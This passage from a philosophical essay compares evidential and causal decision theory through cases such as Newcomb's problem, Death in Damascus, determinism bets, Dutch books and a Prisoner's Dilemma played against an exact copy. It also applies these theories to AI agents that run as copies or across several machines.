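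V and U are therefore equal. Eells concluded that EDT "will deliver correct prescriptions" to someone who monitors his deliberation in this way (quoted in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*).

The first step excludes causes that change the choice without changing any belief or desire. Eells knew this, and assumed that the agent believes the common cause has too little influence on her decision rule to matter. But a cosmic ray that reverses her choice does have enough influence to matter. Knowing her own motives makes the problem worse, because the surer she is that they favour the $1, the surer she must be that only a ray would make her take the $100.

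The evidentialist's best answer here is to evaluate decisions instead of movements. Given that she *decides* on the $100, a ray would make her take the $1, but rays are no more probable than before, so V is nearly $100. This requires her to give that decision some positive probability that doesn't itself come from a fault. The answer works if the ray strikes after she has decided. If the fault corrupts the reasoning that leads to the decision, as it might in the plant's controller, the decision is also evidence of the fault.

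The defence also fails in Evidential Blackmail, but for a different reason. Before any message arrives, the scandal and the agent's payment are independent, and no gene or lesion causes both. They become correlated because the researcher's rule for sending the message excludes two of the four combinations of scandal and payment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an evidential agent therefore pays "even if she has perfect self-knowledge". They add that she still pays if she uses ratification, Jeffrey's proposal that an agent should judge its options by the credences it expects to have once it has decided. On their account, the only way to stop her paying is to make her certain that she won't, which requires somebody else to identify the right choice for her.

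But this depends on what the researcher can foresee. Suppose the researcher predicts from the agent's motives alone, and the agent knows those motives and what they led the researcher to predict. The agent can then infer from the message whether there is a scandal. If the agent departs from the prediction, the researcher didn't foresee that slip, so it is no evidence about the scandal, and refusing has the higher V. For the blackmail to work, the researcher must predict the act itself, including any slips, or the agent must be unable to work out the prediction before it has finished deciding. The second condition is easy to believe of a program whose source code someone else has studied.

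Another reply is available if the researcher predicts by running a copy of the agent, because an agent that reads the message can't tell whether it is the copy. Suppose the researcher always runs the copy, whether or not there is a scandal, and the copy cares about the real money. In 1,000 such situations, an agent that refuses reads the message 1,004 times, 1,000 times as the copy and 4 times in reality. There is a scandal on 8 of those occasions. If the agent counts all the occasions equally, refusing has an expected loss of $1.2 million, against about $100 million for paying, so it refuses. If the researcher analysed the code without running it, the agent would have no reason to suspect that it was a copy.

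Khan identifies a further limit to Huttegger's version of the defence, which relies on deliberation. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has reliably predicted whether she will stay or flee to Aleppo. Survival adds 10 to her utility and fleeing subtracts 1. EDT recommends staying, since she can expect to meet Death either way and staying avoids the loss of 1. Under a causal theory that allows for deliberation, she would flee with a probability of 0.474 if Death's predictions are 99% reliable. Khan shows that Huttegger's model doesn't reliably lead EDT to that answer. The result depends on exactly how the correlation between act and prediction fades during deliberation, whereas in Newcomb's problem the way it faded didn't affect the final choice.

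### Diluting bad news

In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) argue that Newcomb's problem is a poor test of Lewis's charge, because other theories recommend taking one box for reasons unrelated to good news. They offer a case with no predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will torture him if it lands tails and free him if it lands heads. Before that, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes red or green, and the probability of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light is red too. After each round, his captors erase his memory of it. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

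John sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is. Paying can't affect the coin, and he has no later decision that it could improve. For every 200 captives, the average results are as follows.

| | Red lights after tails (100 captives) | Red lights after heads (100 captives) | Share of red lights that precede torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Pay on seeing red | 189 | 29 | 86.7% |

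The captors torture 100 out of 200 whatever the captives do. But those who pay see more red lights, many of them from a rigged device, so a red light is slightly weaker evidence of torture for them. John's credence in torture is 0.867 if he supposes that he pays and 0.9 if he supposes that he doesn't. He cares far more about avoiding torture than about keeping a dollar, so paying has the higher V.

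The case differs from Skyrms's, in which an agent pays not to see inside the opaque box. She is protecting herself from a later choice she would regret, while John gets only weaker bad news. Isaacs and Levinstein compare him to someone with migraines who pays a warning service to send extra false alarms. EDT wouldn't recommend buying the false alarms in advance, because they don't make a migraine less likely. But someone who has just had a warning would be glad to learn that she had bought them. John pays now because doing so is evidence that he paid in the other round.

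Eells's defence doesn't help John, because what matters is whether he pays in the other round, and he is certain that this matches what he actually does now, whatever he feels inclined to do. Ratification probably would help, because once John has decided to pay, he would rather keep the dollar, so paying isn't a choice he would stand by. Isaacs and Levinstein grant this, but they object that a ratification rule sometimes forbids every option, and they say their target is EDT without such additions.

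A second reply is to question the credences. Some philosophers hold that evidence about where one is in time shouldn't affect one's beliefs about which world is actual. On this view, John learns only that he sees red at least once. That is true of 118 captives in 200, and 99 of those 118 face torture. His credence in torture is therefore 0.839 whether or not he pays, so EDT tells him to keep his dollar. This belief rule fits naturally with EDT, and Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study the combination as one way of solving games in which a player forgets earlier moves.

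But the view has strange results. Suppose the captors replaced each flash with a series of three, two of them green after a "green" result and two of them red after a "red" one. John would then be certain to see both colours, so on this view no flash would give him any evidence about the coin. Isaacs and Levinstein also change the case so that it doesn't matter whether the view is right. A second coin decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse. John can't have the same experience twice, so the credences are 0.867 and 0.9 on every major view. For readers who think that forgetting is itself irrational, Isaacs and Levinstein suggest replacing the two rounds with twins who are sure to choose alike.

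Isaacs and Levinstein add that the usual argument for EDT, that its followers end up richer, counts against it here, because payers suffer just as much torture and are poorer. An evidentialist could still insist on counting red lights instead of captives, since "I am seeing a red light" is the evidence John has when he chooses. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, argues that comparisons of results always depend on a decision like this about what to count. Such a comparison proves something only if the agents face the same choice, and the theories differ on what makes two choices the same.

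Schwarz illustrates this with a bet devised by Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. Whichever answer she gets, the Red Sox bet pays a dollar more, so an evidential agent always makes it and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causal agent bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* (2012), reply that the example is subtly incoherent. Ahmed adds that results count only if the agent could foresee them from her evidence when she chose, and an agent who knows she will win can foresee doing better with the Red Sox. Schwarz answers that this standard already assumes EDT. In *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Weatherson gives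 another case where evidential agents predictably do worse, and holds that such cases exist for almost any pair of theories.

Schwarz seems right that a tally of winnings can't settle the matter, but John's case is still the hardest of these for an evidentialist to accept, because John knows that the device has no effect on how many captives the captors torture.

How much EDT would have him pay depends on the prior probability of the harm. If tails had a prior probability of one in a million, a red light would raise it to about 9 in a million for someone who doesn't pay and 6.5 in a million for someone who does. An evidential agent would therefore value rigging the device at about 2.5 millionths of the harm. If the harm were the death of eight billion people, the agent would value rigging the device as much as saving 20,000 lives, even though rigging it only changes a warning light and saves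 nobody.

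## When causal scores are well defined

A causal agent would pay nothing to rig John's warning light, and it can score acts it is certain it won't take. Both advantages come from its causal model, which gives U(a) a value for every act in the model. But the model must include what each act would bring about, and this is harder to specify than it might seem.

In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow describes CDT as a calculation with three inputs: the agent's credences, the agent's desires, and a function that takes an act and a possible world and gives the probability of each result the act would have there. Versions of CDT specify this function differently. Lewis, in effect, used the objective chances at the time of the choice.

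In one of Gallow's examples, Santa has left presents for a girl and her sister, one containing a toy and the other a lump of coal. The girl can put a sticker on either present, which won't affect who gets which present. An oracle who sees the future tells her that the present with the sticker will contain the toy. If her model holds fixed everything that happened before her choice, including what the oracle said, putting the sticker on her own present gets her the toy. Gallow instead supposes that her choice is independent of its causes and works out what would follow from it. In his model, the presents contain whatever Santa put in them, so the sticker is useless. The formula for U works with either model and doesn't determine which is right.

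### Interventions in structural equations

Sjölander writes causal models as structural equations, which are standard in modern statistics. The smoking case needs four. Let G be the lesion, A smoking, Y cancer and W the person's utility:

G := f(e₁)

A := g(G, e₂)

Y := h(G, A, e₃)

W := k(A, Y, e₄)

The sign := means that the variables on the right cause the variable on the left. Each e stands for all the other causes of the variable on the left, such as the parents' genes in the case of the lesion. A full set of e values determines the value of every variable in the model, so Sjölander treats each set as one agent and the probabilities of the sets as a description of a population.

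We intervene on smoking, written do(A = a), by deleting the second equation and putting a in place of A in the others. A doesn't appear in the equation for G, so making people smoke doesn't change how many have the lesion. EDT chooses the act with the highest E(W | A = a), and CDT chooses the act with the highest E(W | do(A = a)). Both averages come from the agent's own model of the population, which may be wrong.

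Sjölander then adds one variable for the agent's model and another for the agent's decision theory, and points out that if everyone follows EDT or CDT, their theories and models determine whether they smoke, so the lesion cannot influence smoking directly. It could still affect smoking by changing what people believe or which theory they adopt. If it does neither, the correlation between smoking and the lesion must come from people who follow neither theory. An evidential agent who knew this would have little reason to treat those people's behaviour as evidence about herself.

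A population average can also be a poor guide for one person. Suppose smoking suits 60% of people and abstaining suits the other 40%. Doing what suits you has utility 1, and doing the opposite has utility 0. CDT agents with accurate models of the population all smoke, so their average utility is 0.6. Sjölander proposes "personal decision theory", in which each agent maximises its own expected utility, given its own e values. If the agents model themselves accurately, they all do what suits them and their average utility is 1. For an agent described this fully, EDT and CDT no longer differ, because an act gives her the same utility whether she chooses it or someone imposes it.

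Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could make the whole population adopt one of the theories, perhaps through education, and asks what the average utility would then be. If the agents' models are accurate and a theory affects people only through the acts it recommends, CDT does at least as well as EDT, and personal decision theory does at least as well as any theory. The second condition can fail in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor may react to the theory itself. With the usual sums, CDT beats EDT only if converting everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the probability of a two-box prediction by less than 0.001. Defenders of CDT could reply that the best theory to spread needn't be the best guide for someone whose boxes are already full or empty.

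The advantage of personal decision theory over CDT is partly a matter of definition. Lewis's formula uses the agent's own credences, so it already gives good advice to someone who knows that smoking doesn't suit her. Sjölander suspects that some authors understood CDT this way all along. The advantage is also small if the agent has near-total influence. An act's utility then varies by at most ε across sets of e values, so the best act for an individual gives her at most ε more than that act's average. CDT picks the act with the highest average, so choosing the best act for each individual gains at most ε over CDT's average.

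### Finding the act in the model

An intervention has to set a variable. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate description of an artificial agent contains transistors whose combined behaviour amounts to an act, but not the act itself as a basic item. A modeller can choose some part of the machine and treat its output as the act, but the causal scores may depend on which part is chosen.

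One of their examples is a machine that might overheat, where some acts take more computation than others. Suppose a computer controls a chemical plant. A rough setting of the valves is worth 90. An exact setting is worth 100, but finding it takes a long calculation that overheats the computer and does damage worth 30. The calculation is a cause of the exact setting, so intervening on the setting cuts the link between them. If the computer expects to use the rough setting, its credence in overheating is close to zero, and the intervention doesn't change that. U(exact) is then about 100, although the exact setting would yield 70. EDT gives the correct value of 70, because the exact setting is evidence that the computer did the calculation.

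The modeller could intervene earlier, on the decision to start calculating, but reaching that decision also takes some computation, and the modeller has to stop somewhere. Soares and Fallenstein think causal models could plausibly represent such problems, but say it isn't yet obvious how.

They also mention an agent that runs on several machines. Suppose three computers run the same program, and each controls one pump in a flooded mine. Running all three pumps is worth 10, running one alone burns it out and is worth −1, and running none is worth 0. If each computer expects the others to leave their pumps off, intervening on one computer's output gives U(on) = −1, while intervening on all three outputs gives 10. The outputs must match, but none of them causes the others, so the causal structure doesn't determine which intervention is right.

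Where the agent's boundary is drawn also affects how much influence the agent has. If the agent is a single computer, the other two are part of the state, and the value of turning its pump on can vary by 11 depending on what they do. If the agent is all three computers, the value doesn't vary. An agent with wide control would presumably run on many machines, so its designers would have to decide which of them count as the agent.

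### A different past or different laws

In a deterministic world, the complete state at any time and the laws of nature together determine everything that happens later. So the past and the laws rule out every act except the one an agent performs. If she had acted differently, either the past or the laws would have been different, and anyone building a causal model of the whole world has to specify which.

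Lewis answered that, had the agent acted differently, the past would have been the same until just before the act, when a small violation of the laws would have occurred. von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2023), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, call such "small miracles" the conventional approach. The alternative, backtracking, keeps the laws and changes what happened earlier. Pruss (2010), in *causal decision theory and determinism*, concludes instead that at least one option has no causal value, so an agent who is sure of determinism can't consistently deliberate. If he is right, CDT has the same trouble with unperformed acts as EDT has with acts of probability zero.

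Arif Ahmed argues that determinism leads CDT to give plainly bad advice. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition, Q, and she must take one.

| | Q true | Q false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Q is the proposition that the past causes Suzie to take Bet 2, and she is certain of determinism. If she takes Bet 2, Q is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, Q is false and she loses $1. But Q seems to be about the past, which she can't affect. Let q be her credence in it. Then

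U(Bet 1) = 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1

U(Bet 2) = q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10

Bet 1 scores 9 more than Bet 2 whatever q is, so CDT recommends Bet 1, which she is certain to lose. EDT recommends Bet 2, since V(Bet 1) is −1 and V(Bet 2) is 1.

Each row of the table has a spread of $11, even though an onlooker would say that Suzie has complete control over her winnings. The spread arises because the table includes two combinations of act and past that can't occur. So an agent whose act determines the outcome can still have a large residual spread if its model combines the act with a past that rules the act out.

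In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends Bet 1 here. Q is arguably only the claim that Suzie will take Bet 2 and that this won't be a matter of chance. In that case she can make Q false by taking Bet 1, and CDT recommends Bet 2. CDT also recommends Bet 2 if Billy settles the bet by watching what she does, because her winnings then depend on her act and not on the past. To get Ahmed's result, Q must be a claim about the exact state of the world 10,000 years ago that, together with certain laws, implies that she takes Bet 2. Schwarz thinks this version resembles Newcomb's problem, with the ancient state of the world as the prediction, and leans towards Bet 1.

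Schwarz finds Ahmed's other case more worrying. Suppose Suzie is 99% confident in a deterministic theory, L. Someone asks her whether L is true, and she cares only about giving a true answer. Surely she should say yes. But if her model holds the past fixed, her answers compare as follows.

| | L true, past leads to "yes" | L true, past leads to "no" | L false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say yes | True answer | False answer | False answer |
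| Say no | True answer | False answer | True answer |

In the first column, L and the past imply that she says yes. If she had said no with the same past, L would have been false, so "no" would also have been a true answer. In the second column, saying yes would have required L to be false, so "yes" would have been a false answer. Saying no is at least as good in every column and better in the last, so under CDT she should deny a theory she is almost sure of.

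In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren attribute the problem to the standard account of what would have happened, on which deterministic laws are "modally fragile". One repair they propose lets the agent consider impossible worlds in which the past and the laws are the same but her act is different.

### Elga's dilemma and the replies

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, turns the case into a dilemma. Causal theorists would like to hold that someone who is confident in a deterministic theory and cares only about speaking the truth must say that the theory is true, and that someone in a problem like Newcomb's must take both boxes. Elga proves that a wide range of decision theories can't imply both claims.

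Let H be the claim that the past, together with L, implies that Suzie says yes. In the first problem, she wins a prize for a true answer. In the second, she gets $1,000,000 if H is true, and $1,000 for saying no, whether or not H is true. Saying no therefore corresponds to taking both boxes. Write P(X; yes) for her credence in X on the supposition that she says yes. Supposing an act shouldn't lead her into a contradiction. If she says yes and L is true, H must be true as well, and if she says no and H is true, L must be false. If she should say yes in the first problem, P(L; yes) must be greater than P(not L; no). Hence

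P(H; yes) ≥ P(L; yes) > P(not L; no) ≥ P(H; no)

So H is more likely on the supposition that she says yes. If the larger prize is big enough compared with the smaller, she should say yes in the second problem too, which amounts to taking one box.

Cian Dorr would keep the laws fixed and let the past vary. On his theory, Suzie takes Bet 2 and says that L is true. The changes to the past might be microscopic, so in the ordinary Newcomb's problem the contents of the box could stay the same, and CDT would still recommend taking both boxes. But in Elga's second problem the payoff depends on the facts that vary, and Dorr's version recommends taking only one. Schwarz prefers Dorr's theory to EDT but isn't satisfied with it. If Suzie takes Bet 2, the past is good for her, but not because of anything she did, so it's unclear why a good past should count in favour of taking the bet.

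Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, adds a bet that defeats Dorr's rule. Suppose Q is now the proposition that the laws, together with the state of the actual world yesterday, imply that Suzie takes Bet 2. Dorr's rule keeps the laws fixed, and "the actual world" refers to this world even when Suzie imagines a different past. Whether Q is true therefore no longer depends on her choice, and CDT recommends Bet 1 again. Schwarz distrusts bets worded this way because an argument can easily slide between two senses of "everything is as it actually is". In one sense it is trivially true, and in the other it is a very specific claim about which world is real.

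Gallow tries to hold both the laws and the past fixed in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*. On this account, if an agent had chosen differently, no law would have been broken and the universe would still have started in the same way. This seems reasonable in a structural model, where an intervention replaces only the equation for the act. But if the laws are deterministic, no complete possible world combines the same laws and the same beginning with a different choice, so the agent has to compare her options without imagining a complete world for each.

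James Joyce argues that if determinism is true, Suzie has no real decision to make, so she should compare her options on the assumption that it's false. Kment responds with an example in which someone can bet on whether determinism is true. Betting that it's true wins $1,000,000 if it's true and nothing if it's false. Betting that it's false loses $1,000,000 if it's true and wins $1 if it's false. Joyce's reasoning seems to imply that even someone who is almost certain of determinism should bet that it's false.

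Kment's own theory starts from a different view of why causation matters. Suppose the world will improve tomorrow if anybody presses either of two buttons today, and Mary is certain to press one this evening. Pressing the other this afternoon would cause the improvement, but you have no reason to press it, since the improvement will happen anyway. Kment thinks what matters is whether things turn out well given the facts that the choice doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. On his theory, an agent should score each act on the assumption that these facts allow that act.

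If she is certain that the unaffected facts settle her act, this assumption is equivalent to supposing that she does the act, and the theory gives the same scores as EDT. If she is certain that they leave all her options open, it gives the same scores as CDT. Otherwise the score is

w · V(a, if fixed) + (1 − w) · U(a, if open)

where w is her credence that the facts settle her act, given that they allow a. Suzie therefore takes Bet 2 and, in the usual version of the question, says that L is true.

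Kment considers the objection that the scores change too suddenly. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem has a credence of 0.5 that the million is there, and the predictor is 99% reliable. If she is certain that the past gives one of her acts a chance of 0.9999 but doesn't settle it, taking one box scores $500,000 and taking both scores $501,000. If she is certain that the past settles her act, the scores jump to the evidential ones, and taking one box scores $979,000 more than taking both. Kment replies that the jump is less surprising once we see that she must assume each act is possible, because what she can infer about the boxes from this assumption changes just as suddenly.

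The formula also implies that if she is evenly divided about what she will do, a credence of about 0.2% that the facts settle her act is enough to favour taking only one box. So on Kment's theory, hardly anyone who takes determinism seriously should take both boxes when the predictor is this good.

### Scores that move during deliberation

A causal score can also change while the agent decides. U(a) depends on her credences about the state, and if the state is correlated with her act, those credences change as she leans towards one act or another. The standard example is Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus.

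Fusco works through a version where survival is worth 10, death is worth 0 and travel costs nothing. The woman starts with a credence of 0.6 that Death's appointment book says Damascus and 0.4 that it says Aleppo. So U(Damascus) is 4 and U(Aleppo) is 6, and she sets off for Aleppo. But as she becomes surer that she will go there, she also becomes surer that the book says Aleppo. Her causal score for each city is about

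10 × [1 − P(going there)]

Once she thinks she is more likely than not to end up in Aleppo, Damascus has the higher causal score. If she turns back and comes to think Damascus is more likely, Aleppo has the higher score. EDT gives both cities a score of about 0 throughout, so its scores are stable but don't help her choose.

In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, the agent ends up equally likely to go to either city. She can act on that only if she can randomise. Frank Arntzenius avoids this difficulty by holding that decision theory should recommend states of credence, not acts.

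The scores change in Newcomb's problem too, but they change by the same amount, so taking both boxes stays $1,000 ahead. In general, an act's causal score can't change by more than ε, so an act that leads by more than 2ε keeps its lead whatever the agent comes to expect it will do. If survival added only 0.4 to the woman's utility and the journey subtracted 1, she should stay in Damascus, and further thought wouldn't change that. If the journey subtracted nothing, the instability would remain however small ε was, though little would depend on it.

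Self-prediction can also reinforce a choice. In another of Fusco's examples, a predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that the agent would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that he would go there. If he is 75% confident that he will stay, U(Hoboken) is $7.50 and U(Secaucus) is $3.75. In Skyrms's model he becomes certain that he will stay, and gets $10. Fusco prefers a version of CDT on which an act is allowed if it still looks best once the agent is nearly certain of doing it. That version permits him to go to Secaucus, and EDT requires him to.

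Fusco uses such shifts to answer Elga. Elga's proof shows that no single set of credences supports saying yes in the first problem and no in the second. But the prizes affect what Suzie expects to do, and so what she believes about the past. She could start with the same credences in both problems and finish with different ones. If she faces both problems at once, they become a single problem with combined payoffs. Saying no is then better in every state only if the $1,000 is worth more to her than the prize for a true answer.

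This explains why the credences may differ, but it doesn't seem enough to make "yes" the better answer. If supposing an act leaves her credence in H unchanged, then P(L; yes) is at most P(H), and P(not L; no) is at least P(H). This holds however certain she becomes that she will say yes, so yes never scores higher than no. To get the verdict Elga wants, Fusco would have to let H vary with the act in the first problem. Fusco takes no position on whether the past or the laws would have been different, and argues that the right choice doesn't seem to depend on it.

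### Bets that lose for certain

Demski argues in *Dutch-Booking CDT* that a bookmaker can exploit any difference between an agent's causal and conditional expectations. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens.) Demski's example is a woman in Death in Damascus who is equally likely to go to either city. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have published similar work.

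1. While she is choosing, the bookmaker offers a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if she survives. Her causal credence in survival is 0.5, so the bet looks worth 0.5 and she takes it.
2. Immediately after she acts, he offers her 0.5 in return for a promise to pay him 3 if she survives. She is now certain that she won't survive, so she accepts.

If she dies, she has paid 1 and received 0.5. If she survives, the two payments of 3 cancel out, so she loses 0.5 either way. She may foresee this loss and still take the first bet, because the bookmaker will make his second offer whether or not she does. An evidential agent would turn down the first bet, since she doesn't expect to survive in either city.

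The argument requires the agent to give positive probability to an act about which V and U disagree. A bet on that disagreement pays out only if she does the act, so beforehand it is worth at most P(a) · |V(a) − U(a)| to her, at the stakes of the original decision. By the earlier bound, this is at most ε · P(a) · [1 − P(a)], which is never more than ε/4. In Death in Damascus, ε is 10, P(a) is 0.5 and the scores differ by 5, so the bet reaches the limit of 2.5. A bookmaker could raise the stakes, but large bets may change which act is best.

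A comment on Demski's essay raises this problem for an agent that goes right only if a cosmic ray strikes. A bet that made going right attractive would give the agent an ordinary reason to go right, so going right would no longer be evidence of a ray. Demski replies with much smaller bets. Suppose the probability of a ray is one in a million. Before choosing, the agent pays a millionth of a unit for a bet that pays 2 units if it goes right because of a ray. While choosing, it sells the bet back for a tenth of that price, because the bet is worthless if the agent goes left. The agent loses 0.9 millionths of a unit for certain.

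But an evidential agent would make the same trades, because given that it goes left, there was no ray and the bet is worthless. If either agent scored its decision instead of its movement, it would keep the bet, because a ray might still strike after it had decided to go left. So this version doesn't favour EDT over CDT, although the Damascus version does.

If an agent in Newcomb's problem is certain that it will take both boxes, the bookmaker can't profit from its causal reasoning. The agent's evidential and causal scores for taking both boxes are equal, and a bet conditional on the agent taking one box will never pay out.

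## What a powerful agent still cannot cause

The smoker who worried about her dead father had a large residual spread, even though she controlled everything from then on, because she cared about something she couldn't affect. For an AI system, such things may include copies of itself running elsewhere, predictors that have already studied it, and distant agents that reason as it does. The system's choice can't affect what they do, but may be good evidence of it.

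### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

Suppose a program plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Neither can observe or influence the other, and each cares only about its own payoff. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses these payoffs:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

The copy's choice is the state. Let r be the probability that the two choices match, whichever choice the program makes. Then

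V(cooperate) = 2r

V(defect) = r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r

Cooperating has the higher evidential score when 4r is greater than 3, so EDT recommends it when the chance of a match exceeds 3/4. For the causal scores, let q be the program's credence that the copy cooperates. U(cooperate) is 2q and U(defect) is 3q + (1 − q), which equals 1 + 2q. Defecting scores 1 higher whatever q is, so under CDT the program defects even if a match is certain.

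The copy's choice changes each of the program's payoffs by 2, while the program's own choice changes them by only 1. The residual spread, ε, is therefore twice what the program controls, and more power over its own surroundings needn't reduce it. Suppose two AI systems each rule a galaxy, too far apart to affect each other. They run the same program, except that one system wants forests and the other wants oceans, and each cares about both galaxies. Each rules some planets that suit the other's aim better than its own. Using those planets for its own aim is worth 1 to it, and using them for the other's aim is worth 2 to the other. This produces the payoffs in the table, although each system has complete control of its own galaxy.

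If both systems wanted forests, the theories would probably agree. Suppose the better of two planting schemes yields 10 in whichever galaxy uses it, the worse yields 9, and each system cares about the total. The distant system's choice still changes the payoff by 1. But the better scheme scores higher on both theories, by 1 on the causal score and by 2 on the evidential score if the choices are certain to match. So the theories can agree even when ε is large, as long as the act with the best effects is also the best evidence that distant agents choose well.

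Agents might make matching choices even if they aren't exact copies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* names two sources of similarity besides exact copying: a shared origin, as when developers build several AI systems from one base model, and convergence, when separate agents arrive at the same solution to a similar problem.

### Whether the choice controls the copy

Critics of CDT find its advice hardest to accept when the copy is exact. Suppose both programs are deterministic and receive identical inputs. If one writes a word on the whiteboard in its room, the same word appears on the whiteboard in the other room. Neither program can make the boards differ, whatever the reward. Likewise, each can get 2 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, and the other two cells of the table can't occur.

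If the program starts out 99% confident that the copy will defect, U(cooperate) is 0.02 and U(defect) is 1.02. Yet the program would certainly get 2 if it cooperated, so the critics complain that CDT relies on an expectation nobody should have. A causal theorist can answer that 0.02 measures what cooperating would achieve given what the copy is probably going to do anyway, and is not a forecast of what the program will get if it cooperates.

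The critics go further and say the program controls the copy's choice, and even the past. Suppose someone copies the program on Monday and both versions choose on Friday. What Monday's program would do with Friday's inputs was already settled on Monday. The critics accept the compatibilist view that a choice can be free in a deterministic world, and they argue that the program is therefore free on Friday to settle what was true of Monday's program all along. On this view, the program controls the past without making it different from what it was, just as people in a deterministic world are said to control the future without making it different from what it was going to be.

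Practice rounds make the idea more persuasive. If you played against the copy for toy money as often as you liked, choosing on a whim or by elaborate rules, and your choices matched every time, it would be hard not to think you knew what each choice would lead to in the real round. The critics admit that this works best for near-perfect copies. Two agents that are merely similar might match when the stakes are real but differ in the practice rounds, where they have no reason to choose one way or the other.

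Uncertainty about which copy it is doesn't help a CDT agent here, because each program cares only about its own payoff and gets 1 more by defecting, whichever one it is. That uncertainty did help in Evidential Blackmail, where the agent might have been a simulated copy whose answer affected the real money.

Control at a distance sounds less strange if we attribute it to the decision procedure that both programs run. On this account, the procedure's output determines what happens in both rooms, without the program in one room affecting the other. This is close to treating the three computers at the flooded mine as a single agent, and it has the same effect on the residual spread. If both programs count as one agent, cooperating always yields 2 and defecting always yields 1, so ε is zero.

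On this account, similar agents also share only some of their choices. Two people who reason alike about simple games might both cooperate, but they would draw different pictures if asked, because a drawing depends on much more of a person than the part that solves simple games. A procedure also controls nothing that happened before somebody first ran it or worked out its output.

Its supporters deny that cooperating throws away a sure gain. Defecting is better in each column of the table, but they think the columns are misleading because they include combinations that an exact copy makes impossible. They also argue for cooperating with an imperfect copy. Suppose the choices match 90% of the time. For this problem, that is equivalent to a copy that is certain to match in 80% of cases and tosses a coin in the rest. Compared with defecting, cooperating gains 1 when the match is certain and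 loses 1 when the copy tosses a coin. The average gain is 0.6, which is also V(cooperate) − V(defect). Everyone agrees about what to do when the copy tosses a coin, so any disagreement must be about the case where the match is certain.

That argument won't persuade someone like Howard Sobel, who thought that perfect prediction doesn't change Newcomb's problem. But it shows that a causal theorist can't defend defection just by pointing out that real copies are imperfect. The critics seem to have the stronger case when the copies are exact, since the program can rule out two of the four cells before it chooses. Their case is weaker for agents that only tend to choose alike, because all four cells can then occur.

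### The wager on a large world

Correlations with distant agents may matter even to someone who thinks CDT is probably right. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruist who is unsure which theory is correct should usually follow EDT, because more is at stake if EDT is true.

The main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine in place of money. The transparent box holds one dose of a life-saving cure. The opaque box holds ten doses if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and none otherwise. If the predictor is 99% reliable, the evidential score V is 9.9 lives for taking only the opaque box and 1.1 for taking both, a difference of 8.8. On the causal score, taking both is better by one life.

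Suppose the agent has a credence of only 1% in EDT and weights each theory's stakes by its credence in that theory. EDT then contributes 0.088 lives in favour of taking one box and CDT contributes 0.99 in favour of taking both, so the agent takes both. But the universe probably contains many other agents who face similar choices. If taking one box makes each of them 1% more likely to do the same, each adds 0.088 lives to the stakes under EDT, before weighting by credence. The stakes under CDT stay at one life, because the agent can't affect what the others do. By MacAskill and colleagues' calculation, 1,025 such agents are enough to favour taking one box.

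The argument needs a common scale for both theories' stakes. MacAskill and colleagues use the same values for both, arguing that the theories disagree about probabilities, not about how good the outcomes are. They show that this scale doesn't always favour EDT. Suppose an agent choosing between boxes of money for charity has an evil twin who makes the same choice with half as much money at stake, and donates it to a cause that does as much harm per dollar as the agent's charity does good. Taking one box is then good news about the agent's donation but bad news about the twin's. Adding the twin reduces the stakes from $9,600 to $4,800 under EDT but leaves them at $10,000 under CDT.

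The argument also needs the premise that people should hedge between decision theories. Two cases support it. In the first, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $1 million only if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone. CDT ranks the two options equally, while EDT strongly favours taking only the opaque box, so even someone 90% confident in CDT seems to have good reason to do that. In the second, the agent facing the boxes of medicine can pay $5 for a book from the future that proves which theory is right. Under both theories, the agent should not buy it, since each already recommends a choice, but refusing seems reckless when lives are at stake. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that the rule for hedging is itself a second-order decision theory, which one could also doubt, and so on without end. Because this difficulty is serious, they defend only the conditional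 claim that if one should hedge, one should usually follow EDT.

An obvious objection is that nobody knows whether the distant correlations are positive or negative. Some agents may tend to take both boxes when this one takes one. MacAskill and colleagues reply that an agent with no reason to think itself special should expect most correlated agents to be like it. They add that an exact balance between the two kinds would be a remarkable coincidence, and that if most correlated agents tended to choose the opposite way, EDT would recommend taking both boxes and the stakes would still be very high.

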